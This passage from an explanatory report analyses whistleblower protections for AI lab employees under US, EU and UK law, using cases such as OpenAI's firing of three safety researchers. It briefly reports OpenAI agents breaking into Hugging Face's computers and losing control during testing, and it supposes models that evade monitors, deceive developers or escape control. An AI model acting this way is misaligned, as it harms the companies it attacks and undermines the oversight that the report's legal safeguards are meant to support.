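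An employee can be the victim of retaliation and still face a valid claim over documents. Jerry Talton was chief technology officer of Carta, which manages records of share ownership. According to Clarke's summary of his allegations in *eShares, Inc. v. Talton, III*, he complained to the board about discrimination against women. He also sent a fired colleague the transcript of a conversation with Carta's top lawyer to help her in a dispute with the company. Carta fired him in December 2022, mainly citing unauthorised use or disclosure of information, and sued him a week later.

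Judge Clarke allowed Carta's federal trade secret claim to go ahead but dismissed the one under New York law. She later let Talton's retaliation claims go ahead. At that stage she had to assume that each side's allegations were true, so neither side had won.

Talton also alleges that Carta treated the dismissal as "for cause" and cancelled 214,066 vested stock options. A lab employee whose shares come with similar terms could lose far more than a salary if accused of mishandling documents.

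An insider can avoid some of this risk by describing documents instead of taking them. The engineer could tell the SEC the log's file name, the date of the presentation and who received it, and the agency could then demand the records from the lab. This would be less useful if someone deleted the log first.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI fired Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni on October 1, 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. The dispute concerns their contact with outside safety researchers, including people working with METR, a nonprofit that tests whether AI systems could escape human control.

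Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, gives the fullest account. Balesni had been campaigning for AI companies to avoid designs that would prevent people from reading a model's reasoning. He says OpenAI authorised him to discuss this with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research, and that he removed company secrets from a proposal before sharing it.

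Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's inquiry into a break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR had hired Greenblatt to help examine the records. Korbak communicated with him on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

On September 1, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but made its reasoning less visible. OpenAI began looking for the source. Balesni says investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages with him. About a week later, OpenAI fired all three.

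OpenAI says it fired the three researchers for violating clear policies on handling sensitive information. Its October 9 statement, printed in Financial Express, describes "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" that the researchers had published. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, the company told NPR that each of them had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI denies firing anyone for raising safety concerns.

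All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Korbak says OpenAI told him only that he was fired for how he communicated with METR, which was part of his job. Balesni says the stated reasons for the firings were a pretext. In their open letter, the three also deny being the source for The Information's article and say they coordinated their outside contacts with board members and executives, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information.

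Wang says OpenAI told her it was firing her for accessing an executive's email. The company had given her access for recruiting, and she says she later asked its IT staff to remove it, but they did not. She opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive immediately. OpenAI says it did not object to the access itself, but it has not publicly explained what it did object to.

The public evidence does not settle who is right. OpenAI may have good reasons for keeping personnel details private, and publishing them could reveal the same information it accuses the researchers of mishandling. But outsiders cannot test the accusation if OpenAI will not specify it. The disappearing messages also make the researchers' side harder to check, because the deleted texts might have shown that Korbak shared nothing secret. Korbak calls such messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley,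 and using them does not prove a leak.

OpenAI's written policy partly supports its position, because it treats unauthorised disclosure to third parties and the use of unapproved communication channels as misconduct. Its promise about reports to outside authorities covers only government bodies, so METR does not qualify. But a rule against unauthorised disclosure does little to resolve the dispute if a manager authorised the contact and nobody explained its limits. According to the blog thezvi, the researchers ask OpenAI in their letter to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

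### Could the researchers sue for retaliation?

The researchers would first have to identify a protected disclosure. Their open letter cannot have led to their dismissal, because they published it afterwards. Their earlier warnings about unreadable reasoning described a danger, and § 1102.5 would cover those warnings only if the researchers reasonably believed they were disclosing a violation of law. SB 53, California's newer AI safety statute, has different conditions.

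Korbak also complained internally that METR would not get enough access. Breaking into another company's computers can be a crime, so he could try to argue that his complaint was about how OpenAI was handling illegal conduct. OpenAI would reply that the break-in was already public and that he was disagreeing about the terms of an investigation.

If one of the researchers established a claim under § 1102.5, OpenAI's public statements would not be enough to defeat it. California places a heavy burden on employers, so the company would need to say what information that researcher mishandled and how it had treated other employees who used Signal.

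OpenAI's dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 could help either side. The company accused him of a leak, and he said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. OpenAI could cite the case as evidence that it enforces its rules consistently. But Aschenbrenner says he was really fired for taking security concerns to the board, so the new plaintiffs could cite it as evidence of a pattern of retaliation.

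None of the three appears to have filed a lawsuit. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty House Democrats asked Altman at the end of October to protect OpenAI's whistleblowers and maintain a pause on its models until independent oversight exists. The letter puts political pressure on OpenAI but does not compel it to hand over documents or give anyone their job back.

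### Is an evaluator a protected recipient?

None of the American laws described so far names private safety evaluators as recipients. An employee who told one about misconduct would have to fit the evaluator into another category:

| Law | Does telling a private evaluator count? |
|---|---|
| Dodd-Frank Act | No, the employee must write to the SEC |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Normally no, but an evaluator hired to investigate might count as someone "working for the employer" |
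| California § 1102.5 | Normally no, because the evaluator is neither a public body nor a fellow employee |
| False Claims Act | Possibly, if the employee was trying to stop fraud on federal funds |
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | No, it covers communication with SEC staff |
| Trade secret immunity | Normally no, except perhaps if the evaluator passes the secret to an official in confidence |

The Sarbanes-Oxley argument would be available only at a listed company or one in a listed group. It would be strongest for an employee who reported shareholder fraud to an evaluator with a contract to investigate it. An evaluator permitted only to measure a model's abilities would lack the necessary authority.

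The answer is different if a government does the testing. The immunity covers disclosing trade secrets to an official at a US federal testing agency, and § 1102.5 protects reports of lawbreaking to a government agency.

Congress has considered a broader law for AI workers, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, but Bullock and Arnold expect that it would not protect disclosures to watchdog groups. The case for protecting disclosures to outside evaluators is that they can often judge a technical warning better than a regulator can, and they can keep it out of the newspapers. But an evaluator may work with several competing labs, and its staff may later join one of them. Letting employees send evaluators anything would therefore create a risk of leaks. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by approving particular evaluators and requiring them to protect secrets.

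Companies can solve part of the problem without a new law by authorising the disclosure. In October 2026 Anthropic gave METR staff "employee-like access" and told its own employees to share information with them, except for categories such as model architectures. Employees who follow that instruction do not break their confidentiality agreements, because the company has consented. OpenAI also promised access to outside assessors, and in mid-November it announced agreements with METR and three others. The fired researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify abandoning such partnerships.

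An insider who has permission to speak may still lack legal protection. Suppose the engineer's lab has invited an evaluator to question its staff, and the engineer tells the evaluator that nobody ran the test described to investors. If the question was within the agreed scope, the lab could not fairly call the answer a leak. But if the lab fired the engineer for it, Dodd-Frank would not protect the engineer unless they had already written to the SEC.

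The evaluator might also have promised to keep its findings confidential. METR has said that OpenAI redacted some of the findings METR could share from an earlier project. Rule 21F-17 would bar the lab from using such a promise to keep the evaluator's staff from reporting a possible securities fraud to the SEC, but the rule doesn't require them to report it.

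## American laws written for AI company insiders

California has had a whistleblower law for AI companies, known as SB 53, since January 2026. Congress is considering a broader one, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. Unlike § 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, both cover warnings about some dangers even when no law has been broken. Neither protects an employee who gives the same warning to a journalist.

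### Who can report under SB 53

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun training an AI model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million counts as "large" and has extra duties. In January 2026, *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), identified only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. The real number was probably higher, because labs do not always publish how much computing power they use.

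Any California employee of these companies can report a breach of SB 53's rules, because § 1102.5 already protects reports of lawbreaking. Only a "covered employee" has protection for reporting a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. The law, as reproduced by FindLaw, defines this as an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Those incidents include the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) if the theft causes harm, and a loss of control that injures or kills someone. They also include a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke deception.

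LawAI finds the definition unclear. It could be read to cover everyone who works on information security, since they help prevent the theft of model weights, or only the safety team members who work on catastrophic risks. Until a court decides, employees near the edge of the definition can't be sure whether they are covered.

SB 53 leaves out contractors, although labs often hire them to run safety evaluations or probe models for weaknesses. An earlier draft covered contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility. The final law is broader than that draft in one respect, because it lowers the threshold for a catastrophe from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50.

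### What the employee must believe

A covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken SB 53's rules or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this in one of three ways:

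- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- by escaping the control of its developer or user.

LawAI points out that a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify. Neither would hundreds of deaths spread over separate incidents, or a huge cyberattack that a person directed the model to carry out. AI risks are new and hard to quantify, so LawAI worries that the threshold will discourage reporting.

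Many safety complaints fall well outside the definition. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI says her concerns had nothing to do with the firing and accuses her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Whatever the motive, SB 53's catastrophic-danger protection would be a poor fit for a complaint about children using a chatbot.

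SB 53's rules on company conduct may help more employees than its definition of catastrophe does. Large frontier developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about those risks or how they manage them. Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

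Any employee can report a violation of any of these duties under § 1102.5. Before 2026, a lab that released a model in breach of its own safety policy might have broken no law. Now a large frontier developer that ignores its published framework breaks California law, and an employee who tells the attorney general is protected even if they are not a "covered employee".

### Recipients and the anonymous channel

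A covered employee can report a catastrophic danger to:

- California's attorney general, including through a state whistleblower hotline;
- a federal authority;
- a person with authority over the employee;
- another covered employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem.

The statute does not define "federal authority", and LawAI warns that the term may not include members of Congress. The wording on reports to colleagues might also exclude a compliance lawyer who has authority to investigate but no responsibility for safety incidents. The Office of Emergency Services is not on the list, even though companies send incident reports there. An employee could still report lawbreaking to that office under § 1102.5, because it is a government agency.

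Large frontier developers must also give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. The company must send the employee monthly updates on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused. SB 53, like OpenAI's own policy, sets no deadline for finishing a review, but the monthly updates help an employee see when nothing is happening and go to the attorney general.

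An employee may use the channel on a good-faith belief, but protection from retaliation requires "reasonable cause", a higher standard. LawAI concludes that an employee with only a good-faith belief would have no claim under SB 53 if the company identified and punished them. Identifying them may not be hard if only a small safety team can use the channel, and SB 53 does not explicitly prohibit companies from trying to identify users.

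LawAI also finds no requirement that the attorney general keep a whistleblower's identity confidential. SB 53 therefore offers less confidentiality than the SEC's programme does to someone who files Form TCR, and it offers no reward.

### What an employee can win

SB 53 uses the same contributing factor test as § 1102.5 and places the same heavy burden on the employer. An employee who wins can recover legal fees.

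An employee can also ask a court for an order against the company before trial. Under FindLaw's text of § 1107.1, which contains these protections, the court needs only reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred. The judge must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other employees out of reporting, and an appeal does not suspend the order. Such an order could help a safety researcher more than damages several years later, if it restores access to the job while the danger still exists. The company can still discipline the employee for unrelated conduct, such as a leak.

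The civil penalty for retaliation is still at most $10,000 per violation, while other breaches of SB 53 can cost up to $1 million each. For a company with more than $500 million in revenue, a lawsuit by the employee is a bigger threat than the retaliation penalty.

SB 53 also bars a lab from making or enforcing a contract that prevents these reports. The draft that the Institute for Law & AI reviewed mentioned only rules, regulations and policies, so it might not have covered individual nondisclosure agreements.

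### SB 53 in practice

The first public accusation under SB 53 came from outside a lab, in February 2026, when an AI watchdog group called the Midas Project said OpenAI had broken its own safety framework by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) explains that this was the first model OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. At that level, the framework required safeguards against a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and the Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

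OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that its tests had found no such ability. But it acknowledged that those tests were indirect and that it had no definitive way to measure the ability. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

An OpenAI employee would have been better placed to make this complaint than the Midas Project, which had to argue from published documents. The employee might have known what the tests found and how executives understood the framework before the release. The employee could also have been protected even if a court later accepted OpenAI's reading, because the law requires reasonable cause rather than a correct conclusion.

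California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July. The claims are for unfair competition and public nuisance, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, so the case is not directly under SB 53. The complaint alleges that about 700 agents took part over two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its testing, which is close to the accusation the engineer could make.

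The complaint cites OpenAI's disclosure to the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Many of those episodes may not have been critical safety incidents under SB 53. The law counts a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone, unless the episode fits another part of the definition. An employee who thought the company should have reported the episodes would need to check which part applied.

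California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has asked anyone with relevant information to contact his office. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports his office's complaint that OpenAI has not answered detailed questions about such attacks. Section 1102.5 would protect an OpenAI employee who gave his office evidence of lawbreaking, and the state's lawsuit would help show that the employee had reasonable cause to suspect a violation.

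No retaliation lawsuit under SB 53 appears to be public. Devin Kim lost his job at xAI in September 2025, before the law took effect. The Spokesman-Review quotes his warning that neglecting safety could lead to "proliferating weapons of mass destruction". That warning would fit SB 53's definition of catastrophe better than it fits § 1102.5.

OpenAI fired Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni nine months after SB 53 took effect. All three worked on safety, so they may well count as covered employees, but they would still have to identify a report they made to one of the law's permitted recipients. According to KJZZ, Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. If that was why OpenAI fired him, SB 53 does not forbid the firing, because those organisations are not permitted recipients. He would have a better claim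 if he could show that OpenAI also fired him for warning a manager about a specific catastrophic danger.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate on May 15, 2025, with five co-sponsors from both parties. The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors. It would apply to almost any business that pays people for work, including hospitals and banks that use AI as well as the labs that develop it.

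The U.S. Senate bill defines an "AI violation" as either of two things:

- a violation of federal law related to, or committed during, the development, deployment or use of AI;
- a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

An "AI security vulnerability" is a lapse that could let someone, including a foreign government, acquire state-of-the-art AI by theft or other means. An employee who found a model's weights on an unprotected server could report the lapse without showing that anyone had stolen them or that the lab had broken a law.

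Sayidali and colleagues call the "substantial and specific danger" standard the bill's defining feature. Like the similar protection for federal employees, it sets no minimum number of deaths. But the bill's wording is narrower than their description, because the violation is the failure to respond appropriately to the danger, not the danger itself. Suppose a researcher discovers on Monday that a model can help make a nerve agent, warns a manager that day, and is fired on Tuesday. The lab could argue that it had not yet failed to respond. A court might reject this argument because it would defeat the purpose of protecting internal reports, but Congress could remove the doubt by also protecting reports of the danger itself.

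The bill otherwise treats internal reports much as it treats reports to the government. An employee could report a problem to a supervisor, or to a colleague they reasonably believe can investigate or act on it, without also contacting an agency. Outside the company, an employee could report to regulators, law enforcement agencies, the US attorney general, or any member or committee of Congress. The bill does not list journalists or private evaluators.

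Under the bill, an employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department. If the department made no final decision within 180 days, the employee could take the case to federal court and ask for a jury. The bill's procedure and burdens of proof come from a law protecting airline workers and are similar to those under Sarbanes-Oxley.

Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes a six-year period for claims, but that is the outer limit for going to court. A separate limit runs for three years from when the employee learns the important facts. The employee must first file a complaint with the Labor Department, and the airline law gives workers only 90 days to do that. Unless Congress set a different period, an AI employee who relied on the six years could lose the claim after 90 days.

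An employee who won their case would get the job back with the same seniority, double back pay with interest, and compensation including legal fees. No contract could waive these rights, and an employer could not make the employee go through private arbitration before seeking relief.

The bill would provide only one of the four benefits of whistleblower status, protection from retaliation, although its ban on waivers would also weaken nondisclosure agreements. It would not offer a reward, require agencies to keep a whistleblower's identity secret, or extend the federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets.

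### Why the bill is not yet law

In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a Senate procedure that skips the usual debate and vote but fails if any senator objects. The bill did not pass, and Legal 500 described it as still pending on November 5. It is unclear whether a senator objected and, if so, why.

The Senate sent the bill to its health, education, labor and pensions committee. Senator Chuck Grassley's office announced in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that 22 groups had written to the committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, in support. If both chambers haven't passed the bill by the time the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse, though its sponsors could introduce it again.

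In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections in an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August that this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. A bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act also contains whistleblower protections. None of these proposals gives employees any rights today.

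### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to Mondaq, which republishes articles by law firms, the act's main duties require large AI developers to disclose their safety measures publicly and report security and safety incidents promptly, and the state attorney general can sue those that don't. None of these duties protects employees from retaliation.

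In September 2026 Letitia James, New York's attorney general, asked people who knew of unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies to report it through her office's confidential portal. An attorney general cannot give insiders a new right to sue their employers by opening such a portal.

In New York, protection comes from section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which applies to every industry. LawAI notes that it extends to contractors and covers substantial and specific dangers as well as lawbreaking, without requiring a risk to 50 people. Section 740 could therefore protect someone who used James's portal. From January, breaches of the RAISE Act will also be violations they can report.

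But section 740 normally requires an employee to make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor, and to give the company a reasonable chance to fix the problem, before going to a public body. The exceptions include an imminent and serious danger to the public, and a reasonable belief that telling the supervisor would lead to the destruction of evidence. A New York employee who goes straight to the portal when no exception applies could lose a protection that a California employee would keep.

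Illinois has also passed an AI safety law, but employees there do not need whistleblower terms in it to be protected, because the state's general whistleblower statute already covers substantial and specific dangers.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Who has protection | Subject | Recipients | Public disclosure protected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Employees responsible for critical safety risks; other employees through § 1102.5 if they report a violation | Catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53 | Attorney general, federal authority, or certain people inside the company | No |
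| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Pending in the Senate | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Federal lawbreaking involving AI, failure to respond to a serious danger, or weak security | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or inside the company | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Starts January 1, 2027 | Imposes duties on companies; employees rely on section 740 | Safety disclosures and incident reports | Companies report to the state | No |
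| New York Labor Law § 740 | In force | Employees and some contractors | Lawbreaking, or a substantial and specific danger | A supervisor, and then normally a public body | No |
| Illinois whistleblower statute | In force | Employees | Lawbreaking, or a substantial and specific danger | Government bodies or inside the company | No |

### A false statement and a dangerous training run

SB 53 could strengthen the engineer's case. Suppose the lab is a large frontier developer and the missing test was meant to measure whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. The presentation would be a false statement about how the lab manages catastrophic risk, which SB 53 forbids whether or not investors cared about it. If the published framework required the test, skipping it would be another violation. The engineer could report both violations to California's attorney general without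 proving anything about share sales.

The engineer would gain less if the test had measured how often the model gave rude answers. Rudeness has nothing to do with catastrophic risk, so the case would again depend on securities law.

Suppose instead that a lab decides to train its next model with a method that prevents people from reading the model's reasoning. No law forbids this, the lab's framework allows it, and the lab has told the truth about it. A safety tester believes the model could escape human control and attack other companies' computers.

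SB 53 covers dangers from developing a model as well as releasing it, so the tester could go to the attorney general before training begins. The danger has to be specific, so general unease would not be enough. Test results showing that a smaller version of the model had evaded its monitors would help, as would a reason to expect damage above $1 billion. A colleague who builds the training software might have no protection for reporting the same results if a court decided that the colleague was not responsible for safety risks.

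The federal bill would protect both of them, and a contractor, if they reasonably believed the lab had failed to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger. It would probably not have covered Jacob Coxon's general warning that competition would make companies careless, even if he had sent it to Congress.

The tester would also risk a trade secret suit. SB 53 stops the lab from using a contract to block the report, but the federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets requires a suspected violation of law, and the tester doesn't suspect one. The tester could reduce the risk by describing the danger and leaving out the details of the training method.

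### Could federal law displace these protections?

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to identify and challenge "onerous" state AI laws. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that the order also told agencies to consider withholding some federal grants from states with such laws. The order did not repeal SB 53. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, argued that "an executive order can't block states" from regulating AI. In *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), the California Department of Justice restates Bonta's commitment to defending California's laws.

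Congress could displace state laws more directly. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, describes a draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated privately in 2026. The draft would have barred states from requiring AI companies to publish safety plans and tests, obtain independent evaluations or report incidents. Wiblin concludes it would have cancelled most of the main AI laws in California, Illinois and New York. After criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite the part about state laws.

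A law like that could weaken SB 53's whistleblower protections without mentioning them. If California could no longer require a lab to follow a published framework or report incidents, an employee could no longer report a breach of those duties as a violation of state law. The protection for reporting catastrophic dangers might survive because it does not depend on those duties, but it covers fewer employees. The general whistleblower laws in all three states would probably survive because they apply to every industry, though employees in California would have fewer AI violations to report.

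Passing the AI Whistleblower Protection Act at the same time would fill only part of the gap. The Act would cover violations of federal law, so it would not replace a lost state duty unless Congress imposed a similar one. Without such a federal duty, an employee would have to show that the company had failed to respond to a substantial and specific danger, which is harder than showing that it missed a 15-day deadline.

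### Should the law protect only reports to officials?

The laws in the table all protect only reports made to officials or to people inside the company. The main reason is the risk that trade secrets and dangerous details would reach competitors or terrorists. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that lawmakers could protect a wider range of warnings if employees had to send them to a designated office able to store secrets safely. It proposes an agency with AI security experience, so that the people who receive a report can understand it.

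That argument holds only if the office can act on the report. LawAI finds that California's Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make companies change their behaviour, and that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if nobody has broken the law. No federal agency has established authority over catastrophic AI risks either. The tester who warned about the training run could therefore follow SB 53 exactly and keep the job, but the training could still go ahead.

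Bonta's lawsuit shows that a regulator can act against a leading lab. He opened a formal investigation in September, served a subpoena around the beginning of October and sued in mid-November. But the lawsuit came four months after an attack that had become public and harmed another company, and his office could rely on alleged violations of law. The case is weak evidence of how a regulator would respond to a private warning about a danger that breaks no law.

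Under Anthropic's draft, only the commerce secretary could ask for a federal order to stop a training run. The secretary would have to prove to a single court in Washington that there was an imminent risk, and the order would expire after 45 days unless the secretary proved the case again. An insider whose warning failed to persuade the secretary would have no other federal official to turn to for such an order. Wiblin suggests letting state attorneys general go to the same court.

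Wiblin also argues that AI is moving too quickly to rely on governments alone, and that public criticism has a good record of changing what labs do. Anthropic's promise to rewrite its draft partly supports him. But Anthropic could respond to that criticism because people had seen the text, and publishing a warning would be dangerous if readers needed instructions for making a weapon to understand it.

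A closed list is therefore much easier to justify for confidential technical details than for a warning that contains none. Lawmakers could keep the secure channel for documents and also protect an employee who, if officials fail to act in time, tells the public that the danger exists. They would have to decide how long the employee must wait. Officials can take months to act on a report of a false statement to investors, but the tester's warning would be of little use once the training run had finished.

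## When European and British law protects going public

In the European Union, a whistleblower who reports to a public authority and sees no appropriate action, normally within three months, can go to a newspaper and keep legal protection. The EU Whistleblower Directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (EUR-Lex, 2019), sets this rule. Member states had to write the directive's standards into their own laws by December 2021.

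British law also protects some disclosures to the press, but its conditions are mostly stricter. An employee in Paris or London may therefore have a protection that the Boeing auditors in *Tides* lacked.

### Who can use the directive

The directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in listed areas, including financial services, product safety, consumer protection, privacy and network security. It covers employees, contractors, shareholders, job applicants and former staff. They need reasonable grounds to believe their information was true when they reported it. They can also report a breach that is very likely to happen, an attempt to conceal one, or conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without breaking its wording.

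A whistleblower may report to an authority without telling the company first. According to Koivula and Koch's guide to the directive for AI insiders, citizenship doesn't matter, and someone based in the EU on a foreign contract can still qualify. An engineer employed in California would not qualify just because the lab sells its model in Paris.

### The three grounds in Article 15

Article 15 of the directive protects a public disclosure if any one of these is true:

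- The person reported to an authority, with or without telling the company first, and no appropriate action followed in time.
- The person has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an "imminent or manifest danger to the public interest", such as an emergency or a risk of irreversible damage.
- The person has reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to an authority would risk retaliation, or that the authority would have little prospect of dealing with the breach effectively.

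Under Article 15, an employee whose company ignores an internal report must still report to an authority before going public, unless one of the other two grounds for protection applies. Koivula and Koch describe the ground about inaction more broadly, as available to someone who reported "internally or externally".

A company has seven days to acknowledge a report and then three months to give feedback. An authority must also acknowledge a report within seven days, unless the reporter asks it not to or doing so could expose them. It must give feedback within three months, or six in "duly justified" cases. The directive's recitals (the explanatory passages before its rules) say six months may be necessary, for example, when a complex subject needs a long investigation (Official Journal of the European Union, 2019).

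Disagreeing with the authority's decision is not enough to protect someone who goes public. According to the recitals, whether the authority's response is appropriate depends on the circumstances and on its duty to check the allegations and end any breach. Closing a case because the breach was clearly minor can be appropriate.

The risk of losing evidence can justify going public immediately. Under Article 15, an authority may have little prospect of dealing with a breach where, for example, "evidence may be concealed or destroyed". A person who reasonably believes this is true of their case does not have to report to anyone first or wait three months.

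The employee still has to explain why an authority could not have saved the evidence. The recitals also mention the risk that evidence will be destroyed as a reason for going to an authority instead of the company, so a court might ask why the employee did not go to one. Suppose the engineer learns on Wednesday that an executive has ordered staff to delete the safety test logs on Friday. An authority that has seven days just to acknowledge a report may be too slow. If the logs will survive for another two months, the engineer has a much weaker reason to skip the authority.

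### What the directive protects

The directive protects a person who meets Article 15's conditions from lawsuits as well as retaliation. They are not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement or disclosing a trade secret if they had reasonable grounds to believe the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. UL could sue Joshua Callington for giving its audits to a newspaper, but the directive can provide a defence to such claims.

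The defence does not cover classified information or legally privileged communications with lawyers, and it does not excuse a separate crime, such as hacking, committed to get the material. An engineer who gave a newspaper the log of the missing test could argue that the disclosure was necessary, but it would be hard to argue the same about the model's design.

If an employee shows that they made a report or public disclosure and then suffered harm, the court must presume that the harm was retaliation. The employer must then prove that it had proper grounds for its actions. Employees cannot sign these rights away.

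Authorities must keep a reporter's identity confidential, but under the directive's recitals this protection doesn't apply to someone who deliberately reveals their identity in a public disclosure. The directive offers no reward, so it provides at most three of the four benefits of whistleblower status.

### Article 87 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI models and systems sold or used in the EU. Article 87 of the Act extends the directive to people who report infringements of the Act (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 87*). Article 87 has applied since August 2, 2026, the Act's general starting date (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*).

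The EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments, on July 8, 2026. The text on EUR-Lex changes neither Article 87 nor its starting date, but it delays the main duties for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 or August 2028, which leaves employees with fewer breaches to report until then. The duties for general-purpose models, which matter more to frontier labs, have applied since August 2025.

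Koivula and Koch warn that some countries may be slow to add the AI Act to their whistleblower laws. An employee in one of those countries could argue that Article 87 applies anyway, because it is part of a regulation, which binds every member state without national legislation. The employee could also try to fit the complaint into an area the directive already covered, such as product safety or data protection.

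The AI Act does not cover research, testing or development before a model or system reaches the market or enters service (Article 2(8), in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Koivula and Koch consider it unclear whether an employee could report risks that come only from a lab's internal use of a model. The safety tester who feared a dangerous training run might therefore have no AI Act breach to report, and so no protection under Article 87.

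### The AI Office's reporting channel

The European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, launched a whistleblower channel in November 2025, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* (2025). People could use the channel to report AI Act breaches for about eight months before Article 87 explicitly protected them.

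According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, people with a professional connection to a company that the AI Office supervises can use the channel to submit a report and documents in any EU language. They can stay anonymous while they answer follow-up questions and check progress through a secure inbox.

The AI Office runs a separate complaint tool that anyone can use. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, notes that those complaints are not anonymous, so an insider who picks the wrong form could lose their anonymity.

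Article 6 of the directive gives people the same protection whether they report to an EU body or a national authority. Koivula and Koch nevertheless expected national authorities to offer the strongest protection, but they wrote before the AI Office launched its channel. The AI Office can investigate the lab, but an employee who loses their job would normally have to seek compensation under national law.

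The reporting channel can also affect whether an employee may go public. The July amendments allow the AI Office to order a company to keep data and documents about AI systems that the office supervises directly, such as a chatbot that a lab builds on its own model. An employee who goes to a newspaper because the lab might delete evidence can expect the lab to ask why they did not ask the office for such an order.

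### The British tests

Britain has left the EU and has its own rules in the *Employment Rights Act 1996*. Under the Act, whistleblowers gain protection most easily by telling their employer. Reports to a "prescribed person", a regulator or other body the government has listed for a particular subject, must meet further conditions. Sections 43G and 43H cover wider disclosures, including those to journalists.

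Under section 43G, a worker must reasonably believe that the information and any allegation in it are substantially true. The worker must not be acting for personal gain, so selling the story to a newspaper would normally forfeit protection. It must also be reasonable to make the disclosure in all the circumstances. Finally, section 43G of the Act requires one of these conditions:

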